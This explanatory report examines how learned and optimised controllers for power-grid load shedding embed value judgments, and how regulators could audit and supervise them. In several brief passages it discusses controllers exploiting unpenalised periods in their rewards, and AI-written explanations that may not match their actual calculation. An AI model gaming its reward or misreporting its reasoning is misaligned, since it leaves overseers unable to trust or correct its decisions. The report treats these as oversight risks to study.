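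Much of the other research comes from competitions that the French grid operator RTE began in 2019, in which teams train a controller to run a simulated transmission grid. The controller mostly switches lines and rearranges connections inside substations to reroute power. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) lists the reward functions that teams and later researchers used. Here are four of them, where "loading" means the flow on a line divided by its limit.

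| Design | Reward for each five-minute step | Reward if the run ends in failure |
|---|---|---|
| Spare room on lines | Sum of 1 − loading² over all lines, with overloaded lines counting as 0 | Between 0 and −200 |
| Busiest line | 2 − its loading, or 2 − twice its loading from 95% upwards | −10 or −300 |
| Energy losses | Power delivered ÷ power generated − 0.9 | −1 |
| Survival | 1 | 0 |

None of these rewards has a term for which customers lose power. A line that supplies a hospital counts the same as an equally loaded line that supplies a warehouse. The designers protect customers through a separate rule that ends the run as soon as any load or generator is cut off. This protects every place equally, but it treats losing a village and losing a city as the same failure. It also ends the run when a real operator would have to start choosing whom to disconnect, so the controller never practices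 making that choice.

The numbers in these rewards are judgments about risk. In the busiest-line design, the reward falls from about 1.05 to 0.10 as the loading passes 95 per cent, which creates a strong incentive to stay just below that point. A failure penalty of 300 roughly equals the reward for a day of fairly busy operation, and the physical properties of the lines don't determine whether a blackout should count for that much.

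Values can also come from another AI model. *Scalable Fairness Shaping with LLM-Guided Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jadhav, Sevak and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which households with solar panels sell power to their neighbours. After each hour of trading, a language model scores how little the neighbourhood relied on the grid, how evenly sellers shared the sales and how closely prices clustered. These scores become part of the sellers' rewards. Each seller's bonus for even sharing is proportional to its share of the sales, so the biggest seller gets the largest bonus. Households without panels can benefit from lower prices, but no score measures whether they can afford the power.

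### A comfort weight that worked backwards

Pashaki and colleagues studied demand response, in which a company pays households to use less electricity at busy times. Their controller sets the hourly payment for each of three homes. For each home, *E* is the energy the household doesn't use, *p* is the wholesale price, *λ* (lambda) is the payment per unit and *C* is a money estimate of the household's discomfort. The reward adds up this expression for the three homes:

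(*p* − *λ*)*E* + *ρλE* − (1 − *ρ*)*C*

The first part is the company's profit. The rest is the household's payment minus its discomfort, with *ρ* (rho) setting the balance between them. Collecting the terms gives a simpler form:

*pE* − (1 − *ρ*)(*λE* + *C*)

Pashaki and colleagues set *ρ* to 0.9 in their main test. Across all three homes, each cent of household discomfort therefore lowered the reward by a tenth of a cent, while each cent the company saved on wholesale power raised it by a full cent. Discomfort rose when the researchers tried lower values of *ρ*, even though a regulator might ask for a lower *ρ* to protect comfort.

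| *ρ* | Weight on discomfort | Paid to households | Discomfort | Company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 116.3 | 67.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 18.5 | 69.1 | 73.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 42.3 | 13.6 | 39.6 |

Raising the weight on discomfort from 0.1 to 0.9 left households with more than eight times as much discomfort and almost no payment. One likely reason is that the factor 1 − *ρ* also multiplies the payments, so a low *ρ* made paying households expensive for the controller. Another is that the researchers added bonuses and penalties by hand, and these pushed the controller to obtain reductions anyway:

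- a bonus of 5 for making no payments when no reduction is needed
- a penalty of 5 times the total payment rate for paying when no reduction is needed
- a penalty of 15 for each missing unit of a required reduction, or 30 if the controller offered no payment at all
- a penalty of 0.5 for each unit of reduction beyond what was required.

Reducing demand too little therefore carries a penalty at least 30 times as large as reducing it too much. The company's average saving was only about 2.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, so when the grid was short of capacity, a penalty of 15 would have outweighed most of the economic terms. Pashaki and colleagues nevertheless say these additions leave the economic structure unchanged.

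The reward also adds the three homes together, so it doesn't show how they share the burden. With *ρ* at 0.1, one household ended up 91 cents worse off and another less than 2 cents. The researchers drew the discomfort figures at random around an average for each type of appliance, such as 3.5 for an air conditioner and 0.4 for a washing machine, instead of getting them from residents. They suggest that real residents could enter their own numbers, which would help someone whose illness gets worse in the heat, if they knew about the setting.

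### Scenarios, observations and past decisions

A controller learns only from the situations its designers simulate. Pashaki and colleagues used Austin data from April to September 2018, and each training day was equally likely to be selected. A controller trained this way would have had no experience of anything like the winter storm that caused blackouts in the city in February 2021. Designers can include more disasters, but then they have to decide how much ordinary performance to give up for better performance in a rare crisis. The organisers of the RTE competitions made such a decision in 2020, when they added an opponent program that attacks power lines during the run.

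The designers also choose what the controller can observe. According to van der Sar and colleagues, most teams based this choice on intuition and knowledge of the field, and none used a systematic method. The usual inputs are power, voltage, line loading and the state of the network. The controller that Hu and colleagues trained receives 187 numbers at each step, and none of them describes the people who use the power.

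A learned controller can keep outdated priorities if its inputs leave out how critical each load is. *Preventive Energy Management for Distribution Systems Under Uncertain Events* (Anam, Vu and Zhang, 2024) describes a controller trained to serve critical loads first, then semi-critical and non-critical ones, by giving each class a very different weight in the reward. The controller's inputs don't include these classes. If a clinic replaced a shop, an engineer using an optimiser could change one weight, but this controller would keep the building's old priority until someone retrained it.

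The accuracy of a controller's observations also matters. In one experiment, Hu and colleagues kept the same simple written rule and changed only its information about demand. With ordinary forecasts, the simulated grid ran for an average of 4.6 days before failing. When a filter corrected the forecasts with noisy measurements, the error fell by about a fifth and the grid ran for 7.8 days. They note that a mistake about demand in one place can affect the network elsewhere, so poor metering in one district may harm people in another.

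Some controllers start by learning to predict what an expert would do. Eight of the 22 methods in the survey by van der Sar and colleagues use this approach, called imitation learning. The expert is usually a simple program that tries many actions and picks the one that most reduces the loading of the busiest line. One team also used such a program to cut the list of possible actions from about 65,000 to 208. The controller could no longer take any action the program had never chosen, even one that might have been better for customers.

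A utility could use its own operators as the expert, and the controller would then learn their habits as well as knowledge that nobody has written down. If Austin Energy trained a controller on its decisions of February 2021, the controller would probably learn to keep downtown on and leave the same residential circuits off, without any record of why. A related method estimates the reward an expert was pursuing from the expert's behaviour, but it could treat a limitation of the switching equipment as a preference about whom to protect.

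### When training stops

Somebody has to decide when the controller is good enough to stop training. Designers often look for the point where the average reward stops rising. For Pashaki and colleagues, it leveled off after about 1,000 simulated days, and they trained for 2,500. The average reward can level off while the controller still handles rare emergencies badly, because they contribute little to the average.

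Anam and colleagues instead continued each training run until the controller satisfied all the equipment limits. A conventional optimiser served slightly more load than the trained controller, but took 15.2 seconds on a 30-bus network, compared with 1.9 seconds for the controller. A test based on equipment limits ensures that the controller has learned to protect the network, but it can't show that the controller has found the best way to serve customers.

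In the same test, some critical loads went without power while less important ones were supplied. Anam and colleagues attribute this to a line that had reached its limit, so the power could only go somewhere else. Someone who saw only the list of outages could not have told this apart from a controller that had learned the wrong priorities.

### Learning a shortcut to a fair answer

The method in *Machine Learning for Fairness-Aware Load Shedding*, from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) in the United States, uses no reward. It keeps a written optimisation problem and uses learning only to solve it faster. The problem contains four kinds of limit meant to make the cuts fairer:

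- No place may lose more than a set percentage of its demand, which was 40 per cent in the main test.
- No place's percentage may exceed a set multiple of the average.
- The percentages at any two places may differ only by a set amount.
- For each of five local traits, a total of the cuts weighted by each place's score on that trait must stay below a ceiling. The traits are disability, language, minority status, transport and housing type.

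The researchers used the same ceiling for all five traits, which is a value judgment.

Much of an optimiser's computing time goes into finding which limits bind, meaning which ones affect the answer. A 40 per cent cap on cuts binds where the optimiser would otherwise cut more, but makes no difference where it would cut only 10 per cent anyway. Knowing which limits bind reduces the problem to a set of equations.

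To teach a neural network to recognise the binding limits, the researchers solved the full problem 2,500 times on a 73-bus grid, raising demand in small steps at two of the buses. Only seven patterns of binding limits appeared, and only six limits switched between binding and not binding. The neural network used the demand at each bus to predict which of those six limits would bind, and it was right 99.46 per cent of the time.

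Solving the equations took about 0.0003 seconds, compared with about 6 seconds for the full optimisation. The researchers measured this with the binding limits already known, so the 0.0003 seconds excludes the time the neural network needs to predict them, which should also be short. The speed would matter most in an emergency too sudden for manual shedding, since an operator ordering cuts by telephone can wait six seconds.

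The accuracy of 99.46 per cent applies to each limit separately. About one shortage in 185 has a wrong prediction if the mistakes always occur together, and about one in 31 if they never do.

When a fairness limit caps the share of its power that each district can lose, errors in predicting whether the cap binds would take extra power from the district it was meant to protect. Suppose two districts each use 50 MW, the grid is 20 MW short, and the cap is 25 per cent. Cutting the more distant district saves some line losses, so without the cap the optimiser would take all 20 MW there. With the cap, the correct answer is 12.5 MW from the distant district and 7.5 MW from the other. If the neural network fails to predict that the cap binds, the distant district loses the full 20 MW. If instead the best plan would cut only 10 per cent there and the network wrongly predicts that the cap binds, the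 equations force the cut up to 25 per cent.

The NREL researchers do not report which limits the network got wrong or which places would have lost more power. They attribute the errors to patterns that appeared in too few training samples, and suggest collecting more samples. Unusual shortages would therefore be the most likely to produce mistakes. A utility could catch most of these mistakes by checking each answer against the full list of limits and the mathematical conditions for a best answer. This check takes very little time, and the utility could switch to a prepared plan if an answer fails it.

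The method has more trouble with ties, because the guarantee that its equations can be solved assumes a single best answer. In the researchers' small example, three places use 20, 30 and 40 MW and the grid is 10 MW short. Their answer cuts roughly a tenth of demand at each place, or 2, 3 and 5 MW. But cuts of 1, 3 and 6 MW also satisfy every limit and get the same score. If such ties occur in the training data, the network learns from whichever answer the solver happened to return, and that arbitrary choice carries over into the controller.

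Engineers also have to decide how cautious the method should be about uncertain demand. The researchers consider it safer to assume high demand, since too small a cut may fail to save the grid. Engineers can set the level of caution separately for each place. An engineer who sets it high accepts unnecessary outages to reduce the risk of a wider blackout, the kind of trade-off Rudner described.

### When a larger fairness penalty backfired

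In reinforcement learning, the obvious way to make a controller fairer is to subtract a penalty from its reward when it takes too much of a shared resource. Mbrice and Liu (2026) tried this on internet traffic in *Fair-Aurora*, a university course report. Aurora is a learned controller that decides how fast a computer should send data. Its training rewards speed and penalises delays and lost data, but no other sender shares the connection during training.

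Mbrice and Liu penalized Aurora for using more than its estimated fair share, then made it share a simulated connection with an unmodified copy. One sender had the connection to itself for the first 50 steps. Their fairness index is 1 when the two senders get equal speeds and 0.5 when one gets everything.

| Size of penalty | Fairness index | Speed of penalised sender | Speed of other sender |
|---|---|---|---|
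| 0.5 | 0.806 | 2.6 Mbps | 0.9 Mbps |
| 1 | 0.854 | 2.4 Mbps | 1.2 Mbps |
| 2 | 0.876 | 2.3 Mbps | 1.3 Mbps |
| 5 | 0.638 | 3.1 Mbps | 0.4 Mbps |

Raising the penalty from 0.5 to 2 made the result fairer, but at 5 the penalised sender took nearly eight times as much as the other. Mbrice and Liu suggest that the controller may have learned to speed up during the first 50 steps, when it had no competitor and faced no penalty, and then to hold on to its position. They didn't test this explanation. They also trained only one controller for each setting, so the drop in fairness could come from one unlucky training run.

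Two unmodified copies of Aurora scored 0.901, better than any of the penalised versions. The penalty did even worse when Aurora shared the connection with a conventional program called CUBIC. Aurora took 9.5 times CUBIC's share without the penalty and 13 times with a penalty of 2. Making Aurora more sensitive to lost data reduced the ratio to 5.2, even though this change had no explicit fairness term, because Aurora slowed down sooner when the connection became crowded.

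These numbers are not evidence of how a power grid would behave, but a grid controller could have the same problem. If its reward penalises unequal cuts only after the operator declares an emergency, the controller might learn to drain one district's batteries just before the declaration, when there is no penalty. The designer can predict the direction in which a stricter ε-fairness limit will change the outcome, but has to retrain the controller to see what a larger penalty does.

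### Does learning make the problem worse?

The best argument that it does is that people can read a written objective. In the optimisation for the three invented districts, anyone can look up the weight on district C. Aurora is tiny by modern standards, but its decision rule consists of about 1,500 numbers, none of which is the weight on anything in particular. A trained controller can also behave in ways its reward doesn't suggest, as the comfort weight and the fairness penalty show. A regulator who approved either formula would have approved something different from what the controller did.

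Reading an optimiser's objective is not enough to tell who will lose power. Someone has to run the optimiser to find out, just as they would have to run a trained controller. In a simulation by Fang and colleagues, equal penalties at every bus, which look fair, left one bus with almost no power. People also can't read an objective unless it is published. Some researchers had not documented their reward functions. Van der Sar and colleagues recovered some of these functions from the computer code and had to leave out others.

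Human decisions can be even harder to examine. Austin Energy's reasons for keeping the power on downtown came out in statements after the event, and Oncor's chief executive and its spokesperson gave different accounts of how the company chose. Nobody can put the same operators through the same storm again with one detail changed. Hu and colleagues could run this kind of test on their learned controllers. They trained five, froze them so they could not change further, and ran each through the same five scenarios with three different sources of information about demand, for 75 runs in all. A utility could use the same approach to swap the positions of a rich and a poor district and see whether the cuts followed the districts' wealth.

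Such tests can't reveal problems that the simulator leaves out. The simulator that Hu and colleagues used leaves out voltage, and a rapid rise in voltage helped cause the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. A controller could pass every test in that simulator and still fail in a similar event. Engineers often leave voltage out of written optimisations too, so this weakness isn't specific to learning. But an engineer can add a voltage constraint to a written rule and work out much of its effect in advance, while retraining a reinforcement-learning controller may change its behaviour in unrelated situations.

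Learning therefore adds more or less to the problem depending on what the controller learns. The NREL method keeps the objective and fairness limits in writing, and anyone can compare its answer with the optimiser's in six seconds. A controller trained on a reward usually can't be checked against a correct answer, and its designers may not find out which priorities it has learned until they test it in a shortage. That is a good reason to prefer the first approach for decisions about who loses power, wherever engineers can write the problem down. Where they can't, a utility would have to weigh a learned controller against what it would replace, the fixed lists and hurried human choices that did badly in Texas.

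## Making a controller's values visible

A regulator needs a way to find out whose losses count most in a controller's decisions, whether the controller is a written optimiser or a learned one. An auditor working for the regulator can try four methods.

| Method | What the auditor needs | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Written record | The designers' settings and reasons | What the designers intended, and who decided |
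| Sensitivity test | A copy of the system with adjustable weights | Which weights determine who loses power |
| Paired simulation | The finished controller and a simulator | Which features of a district change its outages |
| Inferred weights | Past or simulated cuts, and the grid's limits at the time | Which priorities would explain the cuts |

### A written record

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposed a standard document for systems that learn from feedback. The document's six parts cover basic details, the purpose of the optimisation, the people and agencies involved, the technical design, the tests and the maintenance plans.

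Several of its questions would bring out value judgments. Designers have to explain how they scaled the terms in the reward. They also have to list "engineering tricks" that had a surprisingly strong effect, which could include the bonuses and penalties that Pashaki and colleagues added by hand to their household payment controller. Finally, they have to name measures that matter for oversight but are not in the reward, such as differences in performance between demographic groups, and explain why they left them out.

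For load shedding, a utility could record each choice separately. These invented entries are for a controller that serves three districts, A, B and C.

| Choice | Setting | Who chose it, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Least money lost | Utility commission, after a hearing |
| Weight on C | $3,000 per MWh | Planning staff, from a survey about two-hour outages |
| Exclusion | Never cut circuit 7 | Operations manager, because it feeds a hospital |
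| Medical devices at home | Not counted | Nobody; the register isn't linked to the software |
| Tie-break | Order of circuits in the file | Nobody; software default |

The two "nobody" entries may be the most useful to a regulator, because they identify decisions that no one knowingly made.

Decisions to exclude areas from load shedding are easy to miss if another team makes them before training begins. *Barrier Function-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Control of Power Systems* (2021) describes a controller that sheds load to help voltage recover after a fault. Its reward depends on voltages and the amount of load shed, but utilities generally decide beforehand where the controller may shed load. Someone who read only the reward function would not learn which neighbourhoods could lose power.

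Gilbert and colleagues want designers to keep updating the document and to log what changed and why. A utility could also agree on events that trigger a review, such as an outage measure passing a set limit or a request from a residents' group with the power to demand an audit.

Their worked examples cover Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, a game-playing system, film recommendations and traffic control. An earlier policy paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), lists energy infrastructure as one of its three areas of application, but it is unclear whether any utility has completed such a report for a grid controller. The nearest official step may be New York's order of September 2026. According to Utility Dive, it requires utilities to file "a complete inventory" of their AI uses. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that they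 must report twice a year. The regulator would learn from an inventory that a controller exists, but not how it weighs one district against another.

Even a complete and honest record describes only what the designers intended. In the household payment experiment, for example, a higher weight on discomfort left homes less comfortable. The auditor therefore has to test the system as well as read the record.

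### Sensitivity tests

In a sensitivity test, the auditor changes one weight, reruns the same shortages and maps which districts gain or lose hours of power. The auditor then repeats this with other settings of that weight, and with other weights, to find the settings at which outages move between districts.

For the 30 MW shortage in the three districts, the rule that minimises money lost cuts all 30 MW from district C. The table shows how far each weight could change, with the other two fixed, before that result would change.

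| Weight | Present value per MWh | C takes the whole cut as long as the weight is |
|---|---|---|
| A | $20,000 | Above $3,000 |
| B | $6,000 | Above $3,000 |
| C | $3,000 | Below $6,000 |

The estimate for A could be 80 per cent too high without affecting anyone's power supply. But if the true figure for C is a little more than double the estimate, the entire blackout should move to B. A regulator with time to check only one survey should check the one for C.

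An auditor who changes one weight at a time can miss outcomes that appear only when several weights change together. If the auditor multiplies B's weight by seven, C still loses power. Multiplying C's weight by seven moves the cut to B. Multiplying both weights by seven blacks out A, because A then has the lowest weight. Both weights could be too low if the original surveys undervalued all outages in homes.

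An auditor can rerun a shortage through an optimiser with new weights in seconds. A learned controller has to be retrained for every change, because its weights are in the reward function. Each change also needs several training runs, because two runs with the same reward can produce different controllers. Testing five values for each of five weights, one weight at a time, with five training runs per setting, takes about 125 runs. Testing every combination takes 15,625, so an auditor can usually test only the combinations that seem most likely to matter.

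The measure of fairness also needs testing, because a grid can look equal by one measure and unequal by another. Vågerö and colleagues found this for Europe, and therefore urge modellers to state their assumptions explicitly when they present results. An auditor could map the same power cuts by megawatts, by customers and by hours, so that the utility cannot choose the measure that makes it look fairest.

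### Paired simulations

In a paired simulation, the auditor runs the same shortage twice, changing one fact about a district and keeping the weather, power plants, lines and random numbers the same. Gilbert and colleagues similarly suggest comparing a system's behaviour under "counterfactual specifications", such as different observations or available actions.

The auditor first freezes the controller, then runs several hundred varied shortages in pairs and calculates

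effect = average of (hours without power after the change − hours without power before it)

Changing a district's income will often have no effect because the controller receives no income data, so the auditor also has to test proxies, which are inputs that tend to vary with income or race. Meter density is one, since a block of flats has many more meters per megawatt than a street of large houses. Ownership of back-up power is another, since richer households are more likely to have batteries.

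Suppose a controller takes the share of homes with batteries in each district as an input. In the paired tests, changing a district's income has no effect on its outages, but each rise of 10 percentage points in battery ownership shortens them by half an hour a year. If 30 per cent of homes in the richest districts have batteries and 5 per cent in the poorest, the richest districts get 1.25 more hours of power a year through this input alone.

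The controller may have learned to keep those districts connected because their batteries can supply the grid. A designer who wanted to reduce harm might prefer to cut them off first, because their residents can cope better. The paired test would show which rule the controller had learned, even if the reward function did not.

The auditor can't always change a social feature without also changing the physics. Adding batteries to simulated homes, for example, changes how much power they draw, which could change the cuts for purely physical reasons. The auditor can avoid this by changing only the battery figure that the controller receives. But the controller may then receive a combination of inputs that never occurred in its training, and react in a way it never would on a real grid. Running both versions makes sense, with any large difference between them treated as a reason to investigate.

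A controller may be fair even if the paired test shows a difference in the cuts. Most people would want a district to lose less power after a dialysis clinic opens there, so a test that showed no change in that case would reveal a problem. No change can also mean that the difference being tested was too small. A utility switches whole circuits, so adding 100 meters might have no effect while adding 1,000 moves an outage to another district.

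### Inferring weights from decisions

An auditor can also work backwards from the cuts using inverse optimization. The survey *Inverse Optimization* (2021) describes this method as taking decisions as input and returning an objective, a set of constraints or both.

Suppose a controller cuts 30 MW in C when it could just as easily have cut 30 MW in A. If it was minimising a weighted total, the plan it chose cannot have scored worse than the alternative, so

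30 × *w*(C) ≤ 30 × *w*(A)

and therefore *w*(C) ≤ *w*(A). A megawatt lost in C counted no more than one lost in A.

This doesn't prove that C counted for less. The controller could have used equal weights and broken a tie by the order of a list. Seeing the same cut a hundred times would not show which happened, since the order of the list may never change.

An auditor with a copy of the controller can learn more by simulating unequal choices. Suppose a line is overloaded, and the controller can relieve it by cutting either 10 MW in A or a larger amount in C. The auditor gradually raises the amount needed from C. If the controller cuts C up to 25 MW and switches to A beyond that, then

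10 × *w*(A) = 25 × *w*(C)

and a megawatt in A counts 2.5 times as much as one in C.

These calculations depend on knowing what else the controller could have done. Suppose it cuts 10 MW in A and 20 MW in C. An auditor who believes the controller could have cut all 30 MW in either district will conclude that the two weights are equal, since otherwise it would have made the whole cut in the district with the lower weight.

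But perhaps a damaged transformer had reduced the limit on the line into C to 10 MW that evening, and the auditor's model still used the normal limit. C then had to lose at least 20 MW of its 30 MW. The controller could choose only where to cut the last 10 MW, and it cut them from A. A megawatt in C therefore counted at least as much as one in A, and possibly ten times as much. The auditor would have concluded that the controller was indifferent, even though it was protecting C as far as the line allowed.

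A utility could also exploit hidden limits to justify its power cuts. *Expert-Guided Inverse Optimization for Convex Constraint Inference* (2022) points out that an analyst can make any decision look optimal by inferring constraints tailored to it. If the utility always blames a limit that nobody else can see, the cuts alone cannot prove it wrong.

Prices can sometimes reveal such limits. The economist Ali Hortacsu and two co-authors used prices from the Midcontinent ISO, a grid operator in the central United States, to recover transmission limits that the operator does not disclose to market participants, assuming the data contained no noise. *Inverse Optimization via Learning Feasible Regions* (2025) describes an experiment that recovers the layout of a power network from decisions made on it. Local circuits usually have no separate prices, so an auditor of load shedding would still need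 the utility's record of its limits.

### What researchers have recovered so far

The closest studies of power grids infer the costs of power plants, not priorities among customers. In *Data-Driven Inverse Optimization for Marginal Offer Price Recovery in Electricity Markets*, Liang and Dvorkin (2023) estimated the prices at which generators had offered to sell power.

Pirlet, Bolland and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Inference for Estimating Generation Costs in Electricity Markets*, simulated a grid with 24 buses and 12 generators to test whether each generator's costs could be estimated from one day's schedule. They trained a neural network on about 262,000 simulated schedules to return a range of likely costs instead of a single figure. It estimated the cost of producing an extra megawatt-hour well, but gave almost no information about the cost of starting each plant, because the schedule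 hardly depends on that cost once the plant is running. An audit of load shedding would have the same difficulty with a district that was never close to losing power, because the cuts would contain almost no evidence of how much weight the controller gave it.

Pirlet and colleagues also tried ordinary inverse optimisation, which gave larger errors. It assumed that every plant and line was working and that generators bid their exact costs, so random breakdowns and bids looked like differences in cost. An auditor who used this method after a storm could mistake broken equipment for a low priority.

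The best example based on real decisions comes from a chemical plant. Dixit, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization*, studied production plans that staff at Dow had made. They asked a planner which aims might matter, then used past plans to estimate the weight on each aim. Avoiding inventory shortages and keeping production cycles at a consistent length dominated. An expert planner reviewed the results and confirmed that they made sense.

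A utility could study its operators in the same way before training a controller on their decisions. However, the method can only assign weights to aims that someone has listed, and Dixit and colleagues left out some business aims for confidentiality. If operators were quietly sparing districts that complain loudly, and nobody had listed that aim, the analysis might attribute their choices to a more respectable aim that was listed.

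Priorities can also change over time. Cha (2025), in *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks*, warns that even when only one set of weights fits the data, small errors in the data can cause large errors in the weights. In tests on simplified problems, estimating each period separately gave erratic results, while assuming that priorities never changed missed real shifts. Linking the estimates for neighbouring periods was a workable compromise. If the utility recorded when it retrained a learned controller, an auditor can do better by splitting the data at those dates.

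A learned controller may not weigh loads consistently. It might treat one load as twice as important as another in one shortage and half as important in the next. If an auditor finds this and engineers can't explain it, the regulator has a good reason to keep the controller from deciding who loses power.

### The logs a utility would need

The expert Wilden quoted in October 2026 doubted that most utilities could work out afterwards which data an AI system had used, how it had acted and why. This is one person's judgment, so it can't show how many utilities have the problem. But if the expert is right, most utilities could not give an auditor enough evidence to explain a past decision.

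EEPower's *Arizona’s AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need To Prove* (2026), a trade article about a state inquiry, recommends keeping a tamper-proof record of the inputs behind each output and logging every retraining as carefully as utilities already log changes to relay settings. For load shedding, the log would need at least the following.

| What to keep | What it lets an auditor check |
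|---|---|
| Every input, with its time, including forecasts and missing readings | What the system read |
| Limits on lines and equipment at that moment, and who changed them | Whether it could have cut somewhere else |
| The version of the controller, its settings, the order of its input files and any random numbers | Whether a rerun gives the same answer |
| Each command, and whether the switch worked | What it did |
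| Approvals and changes by staff | Which decisions people made |
| Start and end of each circuit's outage, with ordered cuts separate from damage | Who lost power, and for how long |

With these records, an engineer can replay the event. If the replay produces different cuts, something is missing from the log. If the cuts match, the engineer can change one input at a time to see which ones mattered. This is the most reliable way to find out why a learned controller chose those cuts. An explanation that an AI system writes after the event is weaker evidence, because it may not match the calculation that produced them.

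Storing the logs is unlikely to be difficult. The controller that Hu and colleagues trained receives 187 numbers every five minutes, or about 54,000 a day, which would fit in less than a megabyte. A real grid has many more measurements, but utilities already store large amounts of meter data. Getting access to the logs may be harder, since EEPower notes that most utilities license their models from other companies. A utility would have to require that access in its contract.

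### What to publish and what to keep secret

Utilities have a reasonable security objection to publishing their circuit lists. A list of protected circuits would help an attacker find the lines that supply hospitals, military bases and water pumps, and a list of relays would show which equipment to disable before causing a sudden shortage. CPS Energy cited security when it withheld a detailed map after the Texas blackouts.

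This objection does not justify keeping the list from everyone. EEPower argues that regulators need to know what a system does, what authority it has and how it has performed, but not how its developers built it. It adds that utilities already submit other sensitive details in confidential filings for cleared reviewers. For load shedding, a reviewer would also need the weights and the circuit list, because these determine who loses power. The utility could give them to the reviewer in confidence and publish the general rules, such as which types of customer it protects and how it breaks ties.

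The public could then get results by area after each event. Secrecy protects much less at that stage, since residents know when their power was off and satellite images show which neighbourhoods went dark. The work on hidden transmission limits shows that outsiders can sometimes reconstruct what an operator has withheld, and these reports could still reveal protected circuits, because an area that keeps its power through ten shortages probably contains one. Often the circuit will be protected because it serves a hospital, whose location is already public. For less obvious sites, such as a gas compressor station, a utility could combine several areas in the report or delay it.

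Larger areas hide more of the inequality, however, because a ZIP code average, like SAIDI, doesn't show how outages differ between customers. A useful report would also give the number of customers without power for more than 12, 24 and 48 hours, and separate ordered cuts from storm damage. Residents of C could then see how many of their neighbours the utility had cut off for more than a day, and ask the regulator to check the confidential list.

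## Who supervises a controller that acts in seconds

An audit can show which districts a controller favours, but it doesn't give anyone the authority to change the controller. That authority could belong to the operator on shift, the people who approve the system beforehand, or those who review its record. How much each can do depends on how fast the controller acts.

### Approving each action

The most obvious form of human control is to have the controller recommend a cut and an operator approve it. The advisory tools in ERCOT's white paper on machine learning would work this way. This can work well for slow decisions. A utility that rotates outages every hour has time to check the next group of circuits and notice that one now feeds an emergency shelter.

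When frequency is falling, an operator may not have time to check a recommendation. In Texas, an operator can spend a minute checking one at 59.4 Hz and still act on it, but at 58.4 Hz power plants may start to disconnect within that minute.

| Decision | Time available | What a person can usefully do |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic frequency-based shedding | Half a second | Approve the settings beforehand; review the cuts afterwards |
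| Frequency correction | Four seconds | Set limits; switch to another program |
| Routine dispatch | Five minutes | Check unusual results |
| Hourly rotation | Up to an hour | Approve each group of circuits |
| Revision of the circuit list | Weeks or months | Hold a hearing |

Even five minutes between recommendations gives an operator less time than it seems to. At that rate, a controller makes 144 recommendations in a 12-hour shift, and if each takes two minutes to check properly, checking them all takes nearly five hours. If one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, an operator will see a wrong one about every seven shifts, after approving hundreds of good ones. By then the operator may be approving recommendations out of habit, which psychologists call automation bias.

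Some utilities divide the work by type of task instead. Utility Dive reports that Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility in South Carolina, plans to let AI agents carry out some multi-step processes on their own, while people remain accountable and manage the risks. The utility declined to say which ones. This division is hard to make in load shedding, because a routine switching step also determines who loses power.

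### Would an operator notice an unfair cut?

An operator can see on the screen that a recommendation is unsafe if it would push a line past its limit, but an unfair recommendation may look normal because the unfairness lies in a pattern across many shortages.

Suppose three similar districts, A, B and C, should each take a third of the cuts, but the controller picks C half the time. An operator who works through six shortages would typically see C lose power in three of them. A fair lottery would cut C at least that often about 32 per cent of the time, so the operator would have little reason to be suspicious. If a reviewer ran the controller through 60 simulated shortages and it cut C in 30, the chance of a fair lottery cutting C at least that often would be below 1 per cent.

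The screen could help by showing how long each circuit had been without power over the past year. Researchers could test this by giving experienced operators a series of simulated recommendations. A few would overload a line, and a few would cut power to the same district again for no physical reason. Half the operators would see the outage history. The researchers would count how many recommendations of each kind each group rejected, and how many sound ones.

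It is unclear how often working operators would catch unsafe or unfair advice. Even if they reliably caught unsafe advice, they might miss unfair advice, because they train to protect equipment and may not think it is their job to question which neighbourhood loses power next.

### Before use: weights and limits

For the fastest decisions, most human control has to come before the controller is switched on. A regulator can approve the weights, the list of circuits the controller may cut, its rule for breaking ties, and limits on how long anyone goes without power. The regulator should also see simulated results, because a weight can have the opposite of its intended effect, as the one on household discomfort did.

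Data centres already negotiate limits of this kind. Emerald AI sells software that sends data centres a utility's requests to use less power. A company executive told Utility Dive that the two sides agree in advance on the largest cut, the shortest notice, how often cuts can happen and how long they can last. The data centre also sets "hard floors" that protect its critical work. This is a vendor's description of its own product, so it is evidence of what the contracts can contain but not of how well they work in a severe shortage. Households don't negotiate individually with a utility, so a regulator would have to set their floors.

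A floor is useful only if the grid can meet it. The invented utility has 2,500 MW of load and a rotation pool of 750 MW, so it can promise that no circuit will be dark for more than 12 hours a day only for orders up to 375 MW. An order for 500 MW would keep each circuit dark for 16 hours. If the utility moved the 125 MW of relay circuits it could spare into the rotation, that would fall to just under 14 hours, still over the limit.

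The regulator therefore has to decide in advance whether the utility should exceed the limit equally for everyone in the pool or start cutting the least critical of the protected circuits. If nobody decides, the choice will depend on the controller's penalties, and the engineer who set them may have been thinking only about getting the software to run.

### During use: alarms, fallback and override

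A separate program can check each command before a switch opens and block any that breaks a limit. It should be simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly, and should not learn. Besides the usual alarms for voltage and overloaded lines, it could raise one when a circuit has far more outages than the others.

If the controller fails a check or stops receiving data, the utility can switch to a fixed fallback plan. This is a sensible protection against faulty software, but the plan also reflects value judgments. If it is an old list that spares downtown and cuts the same residential circuits first, every software fault will shift the burden of outages back to the people on those circuits. The regulator should examine the fallback plan as carefully as the controller.

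Operators also need to be able to override the controller. ERCOT already lets the operator on shift shed firm load without a superior's approval, and stopping a faulty controller should be at least as easy. Overrides that change which neighbourhood loses power need more scrutiny, since an operator might spare a neighbourhood because a warming centre has just opened there or because the mayor asked. The utility could allow both kinds of override during an emergency but require the operator to record a reason for any that changes who loses power.

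### Afterwards: reviewing who lost power

After each event, the regulator's staff can compare the actual cuts with the simulations the regulator approved. If C lost power for 20 hours instead of the eight predicted in the simulations, they can check whether damaged equipment, overrides or the controller caused the difference. They also need the authority to order a correction, because otherwise nobody has to act on their findings.

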